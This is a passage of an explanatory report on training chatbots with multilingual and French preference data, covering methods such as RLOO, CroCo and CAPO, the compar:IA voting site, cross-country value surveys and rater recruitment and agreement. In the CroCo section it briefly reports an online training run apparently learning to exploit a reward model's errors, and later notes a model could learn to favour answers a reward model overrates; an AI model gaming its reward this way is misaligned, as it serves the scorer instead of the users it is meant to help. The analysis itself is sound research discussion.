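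French may have had less room to improve than Hindi, where the lead was 36 points. But German and Portuguese also have plenty of training text, and their leads were 18.5 and 20 points. With 200 prompts per language, each lead has a margin of error of about 13 points, so French could have come last by chance.

The RLOO model also beat Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, winning 72.4% of comparisons on average. In French it won 46.0% and lost 48.5%, and English was the only other language in which it lost more often than it won. Multilingual feedback seems to have helped most in languages where competing models were weak.

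### Learning from the model's own answers

RLOO's success suggests that a chatbot learns more from its own answers than from another model's. *CroCo*, by researchers in Copenhagen, applies this idea to DPO. The researchers translated 20,000 English instructions into six languages, including French, and had the chatbot write 64 answers to each one. They then scored all the answers with the reward model described in the previous section, whose preference training was only in English.

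The preferred answer in each pair is the one with the highest score. For the rejected answer, the researchers did not take the lowest score. They chose the answer whose score was closest to

μ − 2σ

where μ is the average score of the 64 answers and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 6, the rejected answer is the one closest to −2. Earlier experiments in English had found that such pairs teach more than pairs containing the very worst answer.

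On the French tests mentioned in the previous section, pairs in all seven languages raised EuroLLM's score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for French pairs and 0.2 for English pairs. Supporters of multilingual training would predict this order, but the differences are tiny. A smaller chatbot with 3 billion parameters lost 0.1 points with French pairs and 0.3 with pairs in all seven languages. The gains in open-ended French conversation, also in the previous section, are clearer.

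*CroCo* supports the use of preference pairs more strongly than it supports training on many languages. When the researchers trained EuroLLM to imitate translated answers, its French score fell by 2.0 points with French alone and by 6.6 with all seven languages. Imitation teaches a model to reproduce a text's flaws along with the rest of it. Training on a preference pair responds only to the difference between the two answers, so it doesn't teach the flaws they share. The source of the answers also mattered, since EuroLLM's French score improved by no more than 0.1 points when the smaller chatbot wrote the pairs.

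Mixing languages can also lower scores if the prompt is in the wrong language. In the seven-language version, the preferred answer may be in French and the rejected one in Dutch, so the researchers had to decide which language the prompt should be in. Matching it to the preferred answer gave the 0.8-point gain. Choosing it at random lowered the French score by 2.5 points, and matching it to the rejected answer lowered it by 4.7. This is probably because a pair with a French prompt, a rejected French answer and a preferred Dutch one rewards the chatbot for answering French speakers in Dutch.

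But Italian scores rose by 7.3 points under the same faulty arrangement. The Copenhagen researchers attribute this to the small number of Italian tests and their high variance. That is plausible, but if scores can move this much without a real improvement, a French gain of 0.8 points is weak evidence.

The two groups' results for online training also differ. In the Copenhagen researchers' trial on Danish tests, an online version of DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the untuned model, while the offline version gained about 0.6. The researchers think the online version learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Cohere used a different algorithm and had a judge compare conversations, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that online training will always work better.

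### Adapting to French with 100 examples

A developer may have a few French comparisons and many in other languages. Lin and colleagues treat this as a meta-learning problem, which means training a model so that it will later learn a new task quickly. Here each language is a task. The method looks for parameters ω that minimise

average over languages τ of L( ω − α∇L(ω; τ); τ )

where L(ω; τ) is the preference loss in language τ, ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the size of a training step. In practice, the algorithm copies the model, gives the copy a short lesson on some Italian comparisons and measures its loss on other Italian comparisons. It then adjusts the original so that the copy would have done better after its lesson. After many rounds with different languages, the model should need only a short lesson in French. If α is zero, the lesson disappears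 and the method becomes ordinary training on several languages at once.

Lin and colleagues trained models on Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian, then adapted them to French. The table shows win rates against the untuned model.

| Model | French comparisons | DPO on French alone | Ordinary multilingual training first | Meta-learning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 100 | 53.8% | 66.3% | 66.9% |
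| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 100 | 52.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 40,000 | 54.0% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |

With 100 French comparisons, nearly all of the improvement came from training on other languages, and meta-learning added about a point. The paper's largest reported gain, 33.4 points, was for Indonesian on the smallest model. The other languages don't need to be closely related to French. BLOOM did as well in French after training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi as it did after training on four Romance languages.

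These win rates call for caution because the judge was a reward model trained on the same dataset. For French that dataset was Okapi's, so the judge had learned ChatGPT's rankings of answers translated back into English. The judge may be lenient about language quality. After adapting to 100 Romanian comparisons, the small Gemma model had a length-controlled win rate of 78.9%, yet Lin and colleagues' published sample answer contains basic grammatical errors such as *o socializare inteligente*, where the adjective doesn't agree with its noun. That answer was still an improvement, since the untuned model had answered the same Romanian question in English.

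### Ranking across languages

Answering in the wrong language is a common failure, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, address it directly. For each prompt they take a good and a bad answer in English and translate both into the target language. Training then aims for this order:

good target-language answer > good English answer > bad target-language answer > bad English answer

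The four answers make six pairs. For each pair, the method multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that depends on how far apart the two answers should rank and where the model currently ranks them. The chatbot learns about quality and choice of language together, and the English pair helps where it is weak in the target language.

Lee and colleagues used 3,000 translated pairs per language in Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. The method helped most in Swahili and Bengali. With Llama 3 8B, its length-controlled win rate against a model with only supervised fine-tuning was 61.8% in Swahili and 53.9% in Bengali. Ordinary preference training (DPO) on translated pairs scored 46.2% and 34.8%, so it made the answers in both languages worse than they were without preference training. In Chinese, which has far more training text, the method's advantage over DPO was between 2 and 7 points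 across three models. The advantage in French would probably be closer to that in Chinese, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

OpenAI's gpt-5-chat both translated the training data and judged the results, so part of the gain could be a growing resemblance to that model's style. The ranking also places a good English answer above a bad answer in the user's language, which speakers might dispute. A bilingual engineer in Lyon might agree with that order, but an English answer is useless to someone who reads no English.

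### Borrowing corrections from translators

Synthetic data can also include some human judgment without anyone hiring raters. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) reuses datasets in which people had corrected machine translations. It treats the corrected text as the preferred answer and the raw machine translation as the rejected one. In one German example, the machine had left the English word "Turncoat" untranslated, and the editor replaced it with *Verräter*.

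They took 100 such pairs in each of eight languages, none of them French. Not every pair contains a preference. In another German example in the paper, the editor made no changes, so the preferred and rejected texts are identical and the model can't learn anything from comparing them.

*CAPO* also changes the training loss. It drops DPO's starting model and adds a term meant to reflect how strongly the model favours the preferred answer:

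loss = −log σ( β[log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] + α × log π(y⁺|x) / log π(y⁻|x) )

Here α is a fixed weight, which Pokharel and colleagues set to 2. They say the ratio grows when the model clearly favours the preferred answer, but in the formula as printed it shrinks, because logarithms of probabilities are negative. For example, the ratio is 0.5 if the preferred answer has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −40, and 2 if the two values are swapped. It is therefore unclear why the method produced its results.

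The results in French are nevertheless positive. GPT-4 Turbo scored answers to 80 prompts from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 7.01 for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B to 7.40 with *CAPO*. DPO on the same pairs scored 6.93, so the data alone does not explain the gain. German's score fell from 7.43 to 7.07, even though German was in the training data. *CAPO* also passed 48% of a French instruction-following test under strict marking by fixed rules, compared with 46% for DPO. The French gains are small, but they came from only 800 translation pairs, none of them in French, and carried over to ordinary conversation.

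Unlike the rest of the data in this section, corrections of this kind come from people who know the language. But they record only whether a sentence is a good translation. An editor who fixes *Turncoat* doesn't record whether the answer was useful or its tone suited the reader.

### Avoiding translationese or recognising a better answer

In Cohere's data, the reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. A chatbot could therefore match the reward model's preference in about nine pairs in ten just by learning to avoid text that reads like a machine translation. The researchers partly intended this, since they built the pairs to steer the model away from such text. French users would benefit from more natural wording, but learning to avoid translated-sounding text is much narrower than learning what makes an answer helpful.

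The pairs also can't show whether translation was the problem. Command R+ was the stronger multilingual model, so its answers may have won because of their content. A fairer test would have Command R+ write both answers, one directly in the target language and one in English that is then translated.

This objection applies mainly to DPO, which trained on those pairs. RLOO used only the prompts and had the reward model score the chatbot's own new answers, none of which had gone through a translation system. The jump from 46.3% to 54.9% in unseen languages therefore can't come from rejecting Command's translated answers. The gain depends entirely on the reward model, whose scores take the place of French speakers' preferences. If that model gives slightly higher scores to long, cheerful answers with bullet points, RLOO will train the chatbot to write them in all 23 languages.

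The Cohere researchers checked the reward model against GPT-4 Turbo, and the two agreed on 87.3% of pairs on average. But the answers in this check again came from Command and Command R+. If both judges picked Command R+ 91% of the time, they would agree on about 84% of pairs by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement would be only about 0.22. The agreement could come entirely from both judges tending to pick the stronger model's answers. Marking down translationese can't fully explain it, because agreement was just as high in English (87.9%), where neither answer needed translating.

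Even perfect agreement between the two would show only that one model can predict another's verdicts. The reward model that *CroCo* uses picks the right answer in 90.2% of French pairs on a multilingual test, but those pairs, too, are translated from English. Supporters can reasonably reply that imperfect French feedback is better than none. Settling the matter would require having French speakers compare the tuned and untuned answers, which none of these experiments did.

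## The case for asking native speakers, and the French government's arena

Since October 2024, French speakers have compared chatbots' answers in French on compar:IA, a public website run by the French government. Anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. People who think only native speakers can make these judgments have two reasons.

Native speakers notice faults that others miss, such as a slip from *vous* to *tu*. French speakers may also differ from other users in what they want from an answer, however well written it is. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If French users leaned one way and American users the other, a chatbot trained on American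 choices would tend to give French users the kind of reply they liked less, even in perfect French.

These reasons call for very different amounts of feedback from French speakers. If only the faults in the French matter, a small team could check for them while English feedback covers everything else. If French speakers also want different things, they have to judge every kind of answer. Even then, they are authorities only on the language and their own preferences, since being French doesn't help anyone check a proof or a drug dose.

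### A comparison, step by step

compar:IA began as a "State startup", a small team inside the French administration, with backing from the Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the directorate in charge of the state's digital services. According to Termignon and colleagues, the team set out to make French training data easier to obtain while respecting copyright. They built the first version on the code of Chatbot Arena.

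Without creating an account, a visitor ticks a box to allow reuse of the data and types any prompt. The site suggests some prompts, but visitors use them for less than 6% of queries. Answers from two unnamed models then appear side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation with both. Visitors can react to a single message or vote on the whole conversation. The site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the electricity they used only after this feedback. By February 2026 the site offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary, and had recorded more than 300,000 visitors.

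Science and technology make up 17.7% of the topic labels and education 14.3%, followed by business and finance at 10.1%. Culture accounts for 5.4% and food for 2.5%. The startup Bunka.ai analysed over 175,000 of the conversations and found that people mostly wanted to learn something, get advice, produce a text or look up a fact.

Before publication, a language model screens every conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. Masking only the names would keep more data, but the team considers the risk of missing one too high. The filter probably removes some kinds of request more than others. For example, it is meant to catch letters to the *préfecture* that include the sender's name and address, and writing such letters is a typical French task.

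### How many votes there are

Published vote counts range from 149,000 to more than 250,000 because they count different things. Termignon and colleagues report over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 "preference votes" by February 2026, but elsewhere in the paper the 250,000 figure includes both votes on conversations and reactions to single messages. The second description is probably correct. In June 2026, the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions in separate files, or roughly 242,000 in all.

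That same month, the French Ministry of Culture's site displayed 226,277 votes and a goal of 300,000. The site does not define a vote, but its counter must leave out something that the February figure of 250,000 included, since a running total can't fall. By October 2026 the ministry had merged its files into one French-language dataset with more than 675,000 paired responses and about 208,000 human preferences. The number of preferences is the relevant figure for anyone who wants to train on French judgements, and it is over 40 times the number of French votes that Chatbot Arena had in January 2024.

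The 89% of the data reported to be in French is probably a share of conversations rather than prompts. The published language counts add up to about 401,000 items, which is close to the nearly 400,000 paired conversations in Mozilla Data Collective's *Compar:IA conversations* (2026) and far fewer than the 600,000 prompts. Most of the non-French data is in English (8.6% of the total).

### What developers can do with the votes

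The datasets carry the French state's open licence, Etalab 2.0, but developers may use answers from proprietary models, and from some models with downloadable weights, only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. This limits preference training most, because it needs both answers in a pair. If the site paired its 104 models equally often, only about 52% of pairs would contain no proprietary answer, and the restrictions on some downloadable models would reduce the usable share further. Developers may reuse the prompts and have a permitted model answer them, but no French speaker will have compared the new answers.

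No published result shows that a model improved in French after training on compar:IA's votes. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested access to the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied said they used it mostly to train models. Termignon and colleagues report no outcome from that work. Companies may have used the data without announcing it. Mistral, the best-known French developer, is an obvious candidate, but Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it zero for disclosing the public datasets it trains on.

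compar:IA shows that a government can collect French preferences on a large scale, but no one has yet run the experiment that would show how useful they are for training. A developer would tune one copy of a model on French votes and another on the same number of English votes, then ask French speakers to compare the two without knowing which was which.

### The ranking of November 2025

In November 2025 the team published a ranking of the models, which it updates every week. The team developed the ranking with PEReN, a state office for digital regulation, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model one score, rather than scoring each answer.

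Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with model C. Each gap in score is about 0.41, so A leads C by 0.81, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. A site with 104 models can therefore rank them all without testing every pair thousands of times. But if pupils prefer A and accountants prefer B, the ranking depends on how many people from each group visited the site.

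Mistral Medium 3.1 came first, ahead of two of Google's lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten. The AI school aivancity called the ranking a barometer of perception, objecting that such a vote rewards fluent writing over accuracy, favours consumer products over specialised models and includes no fact-checking.

The criticism is fair, and Termignon and colleagues describe the positions as indicative. Tests of correctness give a different order. According to Artificial Analysis' *Idioma Francês*, the five best models for reasoning in French in August 2026 came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two lists are nine months apart and cover different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But all five models scored 93 or 94. When the leading models are that close on correctness, it is reasonable to vote on the quality of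 their French, which reasoning tests don't measure.

Readers may also suspect favouritism when a French model wins a French ministry's ranking. Hiding the models' names prevents patriotic voting, but it can't correct for differences in how the site runs them. At first, downloadable models ran without a system prompt (standing instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave), while proprietary models typically had default ones. One downloadable model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. Mistral Medium 3.1 is proprietary, so the difference may have helped it against downloadable models, though not against proprietary ones from Google or Anthropic. The team has since made its system prompt policy more consistent, but the older votes remain in the data.

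### Who votes

The team collects no information about its users' age, education, occupation or region, so it can't check whether they resemble French speakers in general. It also can't give more weight to votes from underrepresented groups. Nobody can use the data to find out whether voters in Marseille and Montreal disagree.

Schools probably account for a large share of the votes. The Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, presents compar:IA to teachers as a classroom tool, and PIX, a national platform for testing digital skills, has added it to its course on AI. Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through PIX in 2026. If a tenth of them vote once, that would add 150,000 votes, close to the total number of conversation votes published by June. The ranking could then change because different people were voting, and without demographic data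 the team would struggle to notice.

Visitors may also behave differently from people who need an answer. They tend to write short prompts that test the models, and the site's publicity may encourage questions about French language and culture. Lawyers and doctors have good reason to keep their work off a site that publishes its conversations.

Termignon and colleagues also warn that voters may favour long, confident or emoji-filled answers. They give no measurement for French, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) tested similar effects in English. Participants gave higher scores to answers that were longer, contained numbered points or ended in a question, and lower scores to refusals. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. That is reassuring, but the models had instructions to stay within 50 words, which left little room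 for length to matter, whereas on compar:IA one answer can be several times as long as the other.

For later versions, the team is considering asking users optional questions about themselves and creating separate arenas for professions, with participants it knows. It is also taking the site to other countries. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025), which certifies open projects of public benefit, lists interfaces in French, English, Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian, with deployments under way in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania. The team aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. Danish had only about 1,240 entries in February 2026.

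### Do people in different countries prefer different answers?

compar:IA can't show whether French preferences differ from American ones, because nearly all of its data is in French. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, have the best evidence on this. They had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers. Professional translators had put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

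One answer was Llama 3.3's default. The researchers chose the other three to differ in values, mostly along two dimensions that earlier international surveys had identified. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual freedom and tolerance.

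People within each country disagreed widely, but the countries differed little from one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday requests, whereas the original surveys asked about God, abortion and national pride. The result counts against the second reason for asking native speakers. If the French and Americans are split in roughly the same proportions over how to answer a request for travel tips, a varied group of American raters could represent French values fairly well.

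However, the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default answer, and the countries differed in how often this happened. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. With 3,000 people per country, chance can't explain the ten-point gap between France and the United States. French participants may have liked the default's content less, or the translation may have made it less appealing. The survey can't separate these two explanations. It also can't reveal faults in French written by chatbots, because human translators wrote its French text.

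Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Of these raters, 505 were in France, all native speakers of French. If they worked at the average rate, they made about 33,000 comparisons. Raters were instructed to give their personal opinions and were given no outside standard. But the instructions were in English, and raters had to write explanations in English, so people who knew no English could not take part. Half of the French raters had at least some postgraduate education.

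| | compar:IA | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging | Volunteers, mostly writing in French | Paid raters in five countries | Paid English speakers born in 75 countries |
| Size | About 208,000 preferences | 233,319 comparisons | 27,172 comparisons |
| Language | French | 66% not English | 99% English |
| Answers shown | Two, from different models | Four, most of them written to differ in values | Up to four, from different models, then two from the favourite |
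| Information on raters | None | Age, gender, education, politics and more | Detailed personal profile |

The collection can also be used to check whether raters favor flattery, a common worry about human feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters in the English part of Community Alignment chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest. Results for all languages together were similar, so English speakers did not stand out, at least on this quality.

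### Answers written to differ in values

Community Alignment differs from most preference data in how its answers were generated. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 leading models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, with slightly more variety in French. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30%. Asking the model to write all four together so that they "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

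To test whether this mattered for training, they had GPT-4o simulate a rater who always preferred traditional answers. After SFT and DPO on answers that one model had written independently, Llama 3.1 8B was no more traditional than before, with a win rate of 48.9% against the original. Answers from 21 different models raised the win rate to 56.3%, and the deliberately varied ones raised it to 81.2%. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each kind of data but doesn't measure what people want.

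This is a problem for compar:IA, which shows voters the usual answers of two different models. If both models reply to a grieving user in the same secular, therapeutic tone, a French voter can pick the better-written reply but can't ask for something else, and even hundreds of thousands of votes would not reveal what voters would have preferred. The site is much better suited to detecting bad French, since models differ in how well they write it.

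### Evidence that place matters

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, further supports the idea that preferences vary by region. Its 1,500 participants talked to 21 models in English and rated each answer on a sliding scale. For two thirds of the conversations, the researchers asked them to pick a topic that was controversial or important to their values. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

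Some of this regional variation is probably noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced quite different orders among the ten best models. The choice of topic also affected the ranking. The main comparison is by region, with no separate ranking for France. Everyone wrote in English, so the comparison can't show anything about the quality of the models' French. As in Meta's survey, people within the same country disagreed substantially. Even the model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside others.

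In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn people's answers to a values survey covering 92 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs for 20 countries, all in English. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for several countries. Evaluators in India and Japan picked the tuned model's answer as more typical of their country's values about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance.

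The evaluators judged which answer was typical, not which one they would rather receive, and they saw only the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most. Still, the study separates values from language, because the tuning changed the values without using any Hindi or Japanese. French speakers in Dakar and Lyon may want different answers, so labeling preferences "French" does not identify whose they are.

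The models tuned with DPO also kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' profiles, which the tuning was meant to teach. When Agarwal and colleagues used SFT instead, the models kept 30%. Better data from each country would not be enough if the training method averages out much of that variation.

### Does tuning erase minority preferences?

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) go further in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, arguing that models tuned on mainstream preferences lose the ability to recognise other people's preferences. If so, a tuned chatbot would be a poor judge for any community whose tastes differ from those it learned, and only members of that community could judge well.

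They fed models the preferred and rejected answers from several datasets and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally. With standard English preference data, the average activations for good and bad answers already differed in pre-trained models, and tuning widened the gap by up to 40%. With PRISM, which they chose for its cultural diversity, tuning narrowed the gap or eliminated it.

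The evidence doesn't fully support the claim. The main support is a plot of one small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and the paper's significance tests cover the standard datasets, not PRISM. The distance between averages is also a doubtful measure of what a model can distinguish. On the standard datasets, tuning changed that distance considerably, but a simple classifier using the activations picked the preferred answer about as accurately before tuning as after it. A smaller distance on PRISM therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. PRISM is also a poor record of minority preferences, since Agarwal and colleagues note that over 40% of its participants came from the United States and Britain.

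The same classifier can reduce the number of choices native speakers need to make. Galatolo and Beloucif trained it on 500 human choices, had it label up to 50,000 more pairs, and tuned models on those labels. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, won 47.0% of comparisons against a version tuned directly on the 500 choices and lost 28.6%. The advantage disappeared once the directly tuned version was trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human choices.

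That test used English data. In a separate check on OpenAssistant conversations, the classifier picked the preferred answer 65% to 69% of the time across seven languages, including French, so it may work in French too. If so, a few hundred careful French judgements could help a lot, provided the people making them judge well.

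## Finding qualified raters and measuring whether they agree

A rater needs a native command of the right variety of French to judge an answer well, along with enough knowledge of the subject to catch mistakes and the patience to read both answers to the end. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a French question about who wrote *La Sagouine*. The answer is Antonine Maillet, a novelist from Acadia, a French-speaking region of eastern Canada. A careful rater from Lyon could confirm that a reply was in good French but not notice that it named the wrong author.

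Each requirement shrinks the pool of possible raters. Suppose one adult in a hundred knows enough employment law to judge an answer about dismissal, and one in twenty of those reads carefully and wants the work. A country of 50 million adults would have 25,000 candidates, but a language with 50,000 adult speakers would have 25. French has plenty of speakers, so the main difficulty is the cost of finding and paying qualified ones. Recruitment can also reach very few people in large countries. Agarwal and colleagues counted only nine participants from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil among the 1,500 in PRISM, which collected its ratings in English.

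Even well-funded projects rarely require raters to have every qualification. For HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA, raters of science questions needed a relevant degree and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Raters working in the 13 languages other than English needed only fluency. They had to skip anything that required coding, and all raters had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The French comparisons therefore leave out many of the questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

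### What volunteers choose to do

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where anyone could volunteer to write prompts, answer them in the assistant's place, and rate and rank other volunteers' answers. More than 13,500 people took part, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages. According to OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1*, 45% of the messages are in English, 27% in Spanish and under 3% in French. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to prominent figures in Spanish machine learning who publicised the project. French has 4,251 messages, less than twice as many as Catalan.

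NVIDIA's collection, which used paid raters, is more evenly spread. Wang and colleagues sampled prompts roughly in proportion to each language's share of ShareGPT and had an agency recruit the raters.

| Language | OpenAssistant, messages | Wang and colleagues, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 32,413 |
| Spanish | 43,061 | about 810 |
| Russian | 9,089 | about 480 |
| German | 5,279 | about 500 |
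| Chinese | 4,962 | about 2,440 |
| French | 4,251 | about 810 |
| Korean | 1,553 | about 840 |
| Italian | 1,320 | about 420 |
| Indonesian | 115 | about 170 |

OpenAssistant has 37 times as many messages in French as in Indonesian, and NVIDIA's collection has about five times as many comparisons. Messages and comparisons are different units, but the ratios show how unevenly each dataset covers the two languages.

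Volunteers choose their tasks as well as their languages. Writing opening prompts was so popular on OpenAssistant that the organisers used a lottery to decide which ones to continue, and 78% of the conversations consist only of an opening prompt. A few very active users wrote much of the data. To maintain quality, the site awarded points for each task and deducted them when other users voted an answer down or marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints against them.

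Aya, a project led by Cohere's research community, had similar problems in more languages. Its volunteers wrote and edited example answers for supervised fine-tuning rather than comparing pairs, but they needed the same command of the language. Singh and colleagues report 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 examples in 65 languages, ranging from 79 in Kurdish to 14,597 in Malagasy. Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, five or fewer people produced all the examples. Zulu and Sindhi each depended on a single person, so a chatbot tuned on the Zulu examples learns how one person writes the language.

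The average contributor was active on only five days, so few volunteers gained much experience. One of the most prolific submitted 3,684 incorrectly formatted entries in English, Somali and Arabic, with a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Volunteers reviewed one another's work, and halfway through the project the organisers turned these reviews into a public quality score. They also urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and submissions became noticeably longer. Reviewers already tended to approve longer entries (the correlation was 0.27), so the score may have rewarded length as well as quality.

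### What paid raters earn and how companies screen them

Paying raters lets a developer decide how much work each language gets. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages with the help of Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalised communities. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each language, half of them about local culture, and three native speakers judged every item. Hindi had the most comparisons, with 4,180 pairs of answers, which was less than three times the 1,452 for Marathi, the language with the fewest. The gap is much wider in OpenAssistant, where English has almost 3,800 times as many messages as Slovak.

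Karya's raters worked on smartphones and explained their choices aloud in a recording. This matters because NVIDIA's multilingual raters and those of Meta's Community Alignment had to justify their choices in English. That requirement excludes the people least able to use a chatbot in English.

Pay varies widely. Karya paid 10 rupees for an item that took about five minutes, which is 120 rupees an hour, or roughly $1.40 at the exchange rate of the time. Watts and colleagues say Karya pays several times the Indian minimum wage. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on the rater's country and education. India was one of the five countries, and even the lowest rate was nearly twenty times Karya's.

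Community Alignment also gives the most informative account by a large laboratory of how it screened raters in France. All raters went through training and attention tests, and staff audited their written explanations. But the paper gives a single pay range for all five countries, so it doesn't show what raters in France earned.

NVIDIA hired its multilingual raters through Translated, a language-services company. Translated pays at least the local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for tasks, and lets raters appeal against bad reviews. Of the multilingual raters, 5.0% were in France, 3.4% in Canada and 2.1% in Benin, where French is the official language. Wang and colleagues don't report which languages the raters in each country judged, but those in Benin probably judged French.

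This is rare public evidence of chatbot raters in French-speaking Africa. The minimum wage in Benin is a small fraction of the French one, so raters in the two countries may have earned very different amounts for the same comparisons. Beninese raters may also differ from Parisians in what they consider a polite or natural answer, and pooling their judgments would hide any such difference.

Universities offer a cheaper source of raters. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from English talks by the kind of opinion they expressed. The students practised in class and at home over a semester but did not reach high agreement. This may be partly because none was a native speaker of English, though the categories are also notoriously hard to tell apart. The result is a reason not to assume that linguistic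 training can replace native command, although the students were not judging chatbot answers.

### How filtering raises agreement

NVIDIA's multilingual raters appear to agree very well, with a weighted kappa of 0.857, compared with 0.896 for general questions in English. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also how they processed the verdicts before calculating kappa.

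Between three and five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three verdicts closest to one another. If five raters gave −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, for example, the filter would keep 1, 2 and 2, turning a three-to-two split into a unanimous verdict. They dropped the whole pair if the closest three verdicts were more than two points apart.

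The weighting raises the figure further. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap three times as wide counts nine times as much. If one rater finds the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, the penalty is small even though they prefer different answers. The multilingual raters chose "slightly better" more often than the English ones, so 0.857 is compatible with many disagreements about which answer was better.

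*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.389 without such filtering for HelpSteer2, an earlier English collection from NVIDIA. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a companion collection that went through a similar filter. Filtering probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because raters scored each answer separately for HelpSteer2 and compared answers directly for HelpSteer2-Preference. In MultiPref, another English collection, four people judged each pair of answers. They disagreed about the winner in about 39% of pairs, not counting those on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Low agreement is therefore not limited to French or to languages with few trained raters.

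Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) had people assess Hindi texts and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. It was 0.72 for grammar and readability but only 0.46 for coherence. A French panel would probably also agree more about grammar than about whether an answer was useful. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports an agreement of 0.84 across 47 language varieties, a result of detailed scoring instructions as well as the choice of raters.

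Karya's raters agreed more when comparing two answers (a kappa of 0.54) than when scoring answers separately (0.49), and most of those asked found comparing easier. In comparisons, agreement was lower on cultural questions (0.50) than on health and finance (0.57), though native speakers are hardest to replace on cultural questions. One such question was why a Telugu-speaking woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

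### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement figure can be turned into an estimate of how often raters are right. Suppose that one answer in each pair is truly better and that every rater identifies it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. With the agreement of 63% that Wu and colleagues cite for English,

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

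p = [1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1)] / 2 ≈ 0.755

The equation has a second solution, 0.245, which would mean that raters usually pick the worse answer. Leaving that aside, each rater is right about 75.5% of the time. If three people vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.85

Tripling the cost therefore raises accuracy from 75.5% to 85%. A panel of five would be right about 90% of the time.

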